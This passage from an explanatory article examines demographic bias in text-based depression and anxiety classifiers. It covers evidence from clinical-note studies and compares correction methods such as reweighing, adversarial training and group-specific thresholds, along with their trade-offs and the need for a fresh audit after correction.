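People in the second group use "I" more whether or not they have depression, so the program wrongly flags half of those without it. It still distinguishes people with depression from those without it as well as it does in the reference group. Raising the threshold to 8% for the second group would match the reference group's results, catching 63% of cases and wrongly flagging 16% of people without depression. No threshold helps the group whose use of "I" doesn't change with mood, because to catch 63% of its cases, the program would also have to flag 63% of its members without depression.

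Real data contain rough parallels to both groups. In *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service*, a study of young people, first-person singular pronouns were associated with psychiatric symptoms, and female users wrote them more often than male users. Some of that difference may exist because the female users had more symptoms, not because they use these pronouns more whatever their mood. The Black Facebook users in the study by Rai and colleagues resemble the group whose use of "I" isn't related to depression. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* also found that these pronouns mattered little for detecting depression, perhaps because depressed users often left out the subject of a sentence.

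A real classifier uses many markers, so it may still work after losing one. Rai and colleagues trained a model on Black users that did poorly even on other Black users. Either a weaker signal or high variance from a small training set could explain this result.

Few researchers have looked at how expression varies between demographic groups. Straw and Callison-Burch, in *Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models*, reviewed 52 articles and found only two that discussed it.

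### Evidence from clinical notes

Clinicians write the clinical notes, so a gap can also come from how they describe patients. Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, used notes from a US children's hospital to predict which children would receive an anxiety diagnosis. They trained a separate model for each of five ages. They matched each child who had a diagnosis with a child of the same age and sex who didn't, so different base rates can't explain a gap between boys and girls.

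The models were weak, averaging 61% accuracy where guessing would give 50%. They missed 45% of the girls with anxiety and 36% of the boys with anxiety, while false positive rates were about equal on average. The last two columns of the table below come from subtracting the published figures for boys and girls.

| Age | Boys missed | Girls missed | Gap | Gap after filtering the notes | Extra words in boys' notes |
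|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 37% | 13 points | 2 points | 696 |
| 8 | 58% | 62% | 4 points | 0 points | 755 |
| 10 | 28% | 36% | 8 points | 14 points | 732 |
| 12 | 28% | 36% | 8 points | 9 points | 505 |
| 15 | 42% | 55% | 13 points | 7 points | 27 |

Ive and colleagues give no confidence intervals. With roughly 1,000 children in each test set, the average gap of 9 points has a 95% interval of about 5 to 13 points, so it is probably real.

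The explanation is less certain. Ive and colleagues point to differences in vocabulary and in the length of the notes, which averaged about 540 more words for boys. But at age 15 the notes were almost equally long and the gap was as large as at any age. The models also used only about 730 words per child of either sex, so most of the extra text was left out. Vocabulary overlapped least at ages 5 and 15, where the gap was largest, but those ages also had the most unequal numbers of boys and girls. A smaller set of notes contains fewer distinct words, which alone lowers the overlap. A more promising explanation is that boys' notes came more often from specialists, such as neurologists, while girls' notes came mostly from general and developmental pediatrics.

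The researchers tried two corrections to the training notes. Replacing names and gendered pronouns with neutral words did not narrow the average gap, which suggests that those words were not the main cause. Removing the 20% of sentences with the least distinctive vocabulary cut the average gap by 27%, to about 6.5 points. The gap at age 10 was wider than this average, and boys' false positive rate rose from 37% to 44%, though the classifier caught no larger share of boys' cases. Without repeated training runs, a reduction of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance.

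The study has since appeared in a journal. *International Team Advances Fairer, More Accurate AI for Children with Anxiety* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026) describes the gap as most pronounced in adolescence, but in the 2025 figures it was just as large at age 5.

Valentine, Lepow and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, examined patients' notes rather than a classifier's errors. They used a language model, Mistral, to label each sentence in the first emergency psychiatric notes of 29,005 patients as negative, neutral or positive. Negative sentences made up 28% of the notes for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia or a related disorder, compared with 22% for patients with other diagnoses, such as depression.

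Negative sentences made up 24% of Black patients' notes, a higher share than for most other groups. But their notes were the shortest and didn't contain more negative sentences, averaging 6.6 compared with 7.1 for Asian patients. Race accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in the share. A classifier trained on these notes could therefore treat Black patients differently because clinicians wrote less about them, even if the clinicians didn't write more harshly.

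Valentine and colleagues also report that Black patients had higher odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis, and that this difference was no longer significant once their model included negative language. The second result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model let the effect of negative language vary by race. So, as the formula is written, the coefficient for race describes only patients with no negative sentences.

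Severe illness could also lead to both negative descriptions and a schizophrenia diagnosis. Valentine and colleagues reply that Mistral left the most explicit sentences unlabeled, which would exclude the worst symptoms. But fewer than 1% of sentences went unlabeled, too few to remove the effect of severity. The study still gives a reason to distrust both the notes and the diagnoses as training data, since the same clinicians produce both.

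### What each correction changes

Rebalancing changes the training data. A common version, reweighing, gives each person this weight:

weight = share of everyone with that label / share of the person's group with that label

Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of men and women, and 10% of the men and 20% of the women have depression, so the overall rate is 15%. Each man with depression gets a weight of 0.15/0.10, or 1.5, and each woman with depression gets 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. After weighting, depression is equally common in both groups, so the model can't gain accuracy just by predicting depression less often for men.

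Reweighing can reduce overamplification, but giving a man's data 1.5 times the weight adds no new writing by men. It also doesn't correct wrong labels or supply a missing signal. Dropping people from the larger groups has a further drawback because the model learns less about everyone who remains, as the Twitter experiments showed.

Fairness-aware training changes the objective a model is trained on. For example, the worst-group loss that Junias and colleagues tried on interviews raised sensitivity but also produced many more false alarms. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict each person's group from the main model's internal numbers, and the main model is penalized when the prediction is correct. This pushes the main model to discard markers that reveal the group. In the toy model, it would discourage the use of "I", the only marker there is. Shah and colleagues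 cite evidence that traces of demographic information survive adversarial training. In Yang and colleagues' work on the sound of speech, removing such information narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

Some corrections adjust a trained model's output without changing the model itself. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025), whose method also uses audio, estimates the direct effect of gender on each prediction and subtracts it. It reports better fairness and accuracy on the DAIC interviews, which include only a few dozen people with depression.

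A simpler adjustment is to give each group its own threshold. Suppose a program predicts PHQ-9 scores that average 12 for women with depression and 6 for women without it. For men, the averages are 9 and 5. The standard deviation is 4 points in all four categories, so the program is worse at separating men with depression from men without it. Of the 1,000 men, 100 have depression.

| | Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Cases caught | False alarms |
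|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 | 69% | 16% | – | – |
| Men, same threshold | 10 | 40% | 11% | 40 | 95 |
| Men, separate threshold | 7 | 69% | 31% | 69 | 278 |

Lowering the men's threshold to 7 equalizes sensitivity and identifies 29 more men with depression. It also produces 183 more false positives, about six for each additional man identified, and makes the men's false positive rate twice the women's. The developer could instead equalize sensitivity by raising the women's threshold to 13, which would miss 29 more of every 100 women with depression without identifying any more men who have it. Either change would reduce the equal opportunity difference, the gap in sensitivity between the groups, to zero.

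### Corrections in four populations

The broadest comparison of corrections for depression prediction doesn't use writing. Dang and colleagues trained models on questionnaire answers, health data and life circumstances from four populations:

- 911 young people in a US study of child maltreatment
- 4,184 French university students
- 36,259 participants in a US national health survey
- 461,033 people in the UK Biobank, a long-running health study

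The results say nothing about how groups express depression, but the methods can be applied to any classifier that outputs a probability.

Before correction, sensitivity was higher for women than for men by 41 percentage points in the maltreatment study, 17 in the US survey and 11 in the UK Biobank. Dang and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps in the last two to larger samples and more predictors. This is plausible because sex was the most important predictor in the maltreatment study and ranked much lower in the other two. But the studies also differed in age range and in how they defined depression.

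In the US survey, the model detected a larger share of cases among people with low incomes than among those with high incomes. Reweighing reduced that gap from 25 percentage points to 9.

Dang and colleagues compared five corrections in 32 combinations of model, dataset and attribute. Their own method, which uses separate thresholds, scored best in 18 combinations and reweighing in 12. Two other methods, both more elaborate, scored best in one each. Deleting the attribute from the data never scored best, presumably because other variables still revealed it. Deleting a stated gender from a text would have the same weakness if the person's word choice reveals it.

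The 18 wins call for some caution, because the scoring formula rewarded equal sensitivity, which the winning method is designed to produce. The method keeps the usual threshold for well-served groups and lowers it for the others until their sensitivity in the training data matches that of the whole population. This leads to more false alarms in those other groups, whereas reweighing also reduced false alarms in the groups that were already well served. Dang and colleagues therefore suggest separate thresholds for primary care, where a flag leads to further assessment, and reweighing for specialist care.

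In the maltreatment study, every method that narrowed the gap between the sexes also clearly reduced balanced accuracy. Correcting for one attribute often, but not always, widened the gap for another.

### Objections to separate thresholds

Separate thresholds for men and women account for the different risks that the same score can imply. In the example above, if 10% of each sex has depression, a score of 8 implies a risk of about 12% for a man and 7% for a woman, so a single threshold would treat people at the same risk differently. The most common objection to separate thresholds is that two people with the same score get different treatment, since a man with a score of 8 is flagged and a woman isn't.

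That reply justifies only part of the change. A woman at the threshold of 10 has a 14% risk, and a man has the same risk at a score of 8.5. Lowering the men's threshold to 8.5 would treat equal risks equally and raise men's sensitivity from 40% to 55%. Lowering it to 7 would flag men at a 10% risk but not women at the same risk. A clinic may still choose 7 to miss fewer men, but it should give that as its reason and not present the choice as a correction to the score.

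Another objection is that the extra false alarms fall on the group the correction is supposed to help. If a flag leads to a short conversation with a nurse, finding 29 men with depression may justify 183 such conversations, but not if the flag itself can do harm.

Separate thresholds also require a group label for each person. Many text tools don't have one, and guessing it from the writing would give some people the wrong threshold. Nonbinary and multiracial people may have no threshold set for them. A clinic can ask patients for their group, but some will decline. Reweighing avoids this problem because it needs group labels only during training.

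Chen, Johansson and Sontag object to methods that equalize error rates by changing some people's predictions at random, which they consider unjustifiable in clinical tasks. A fixed threshold for each group involves no randomness, but their broader point still applies. They argue that developers should consider trading accuracy for equality only when the model is already close to the best possible and they can't measure anything more. In depression screening, developers usually can measure more. For example, a clinic can give the PHQ-9 questionnaire to patients whose text it finds uninformative.

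### Why a corrected model needs a new audit

A correction can look better than it is when it is tested on the same people used to choose it. Suppose a developer lowers the threshold for a minority group until the program catches 21 of the group's 26 cases in the data, or 81%. Because the threshold was fitted to only those 26 people, its true sensitivity typically differs from 81% by about 8 points, and could easily be 70% or 90% among new patients. Dang and colleagues also warn that good thresholds are hard to find for small groups.

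The more corrections a developer tries, the more the smallest measured gap tends to understate the true one. If five corrections all leave a true gap of 10 points, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 8 points, the smallest of the five measured gaps will average about 1 point. Measurements on the same people are not independent, so the understatement would usually be smaller, but the developer would still tend to pick a correction that looked better by chance.

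The new audit should use data from people whose data were not used to train the model or choose the correction, and who resemble the people the tool will serve. Jiang and colleagues caution that the mix of groups in their data may not match real use, and that mental health conditions could be linked to group membership elsewhere, even though they found no significant link in their data. The developer should finalize the model and every threshold before the audit. The auditor should also check the groups that the correction did not target, since their predictions may have become worse.
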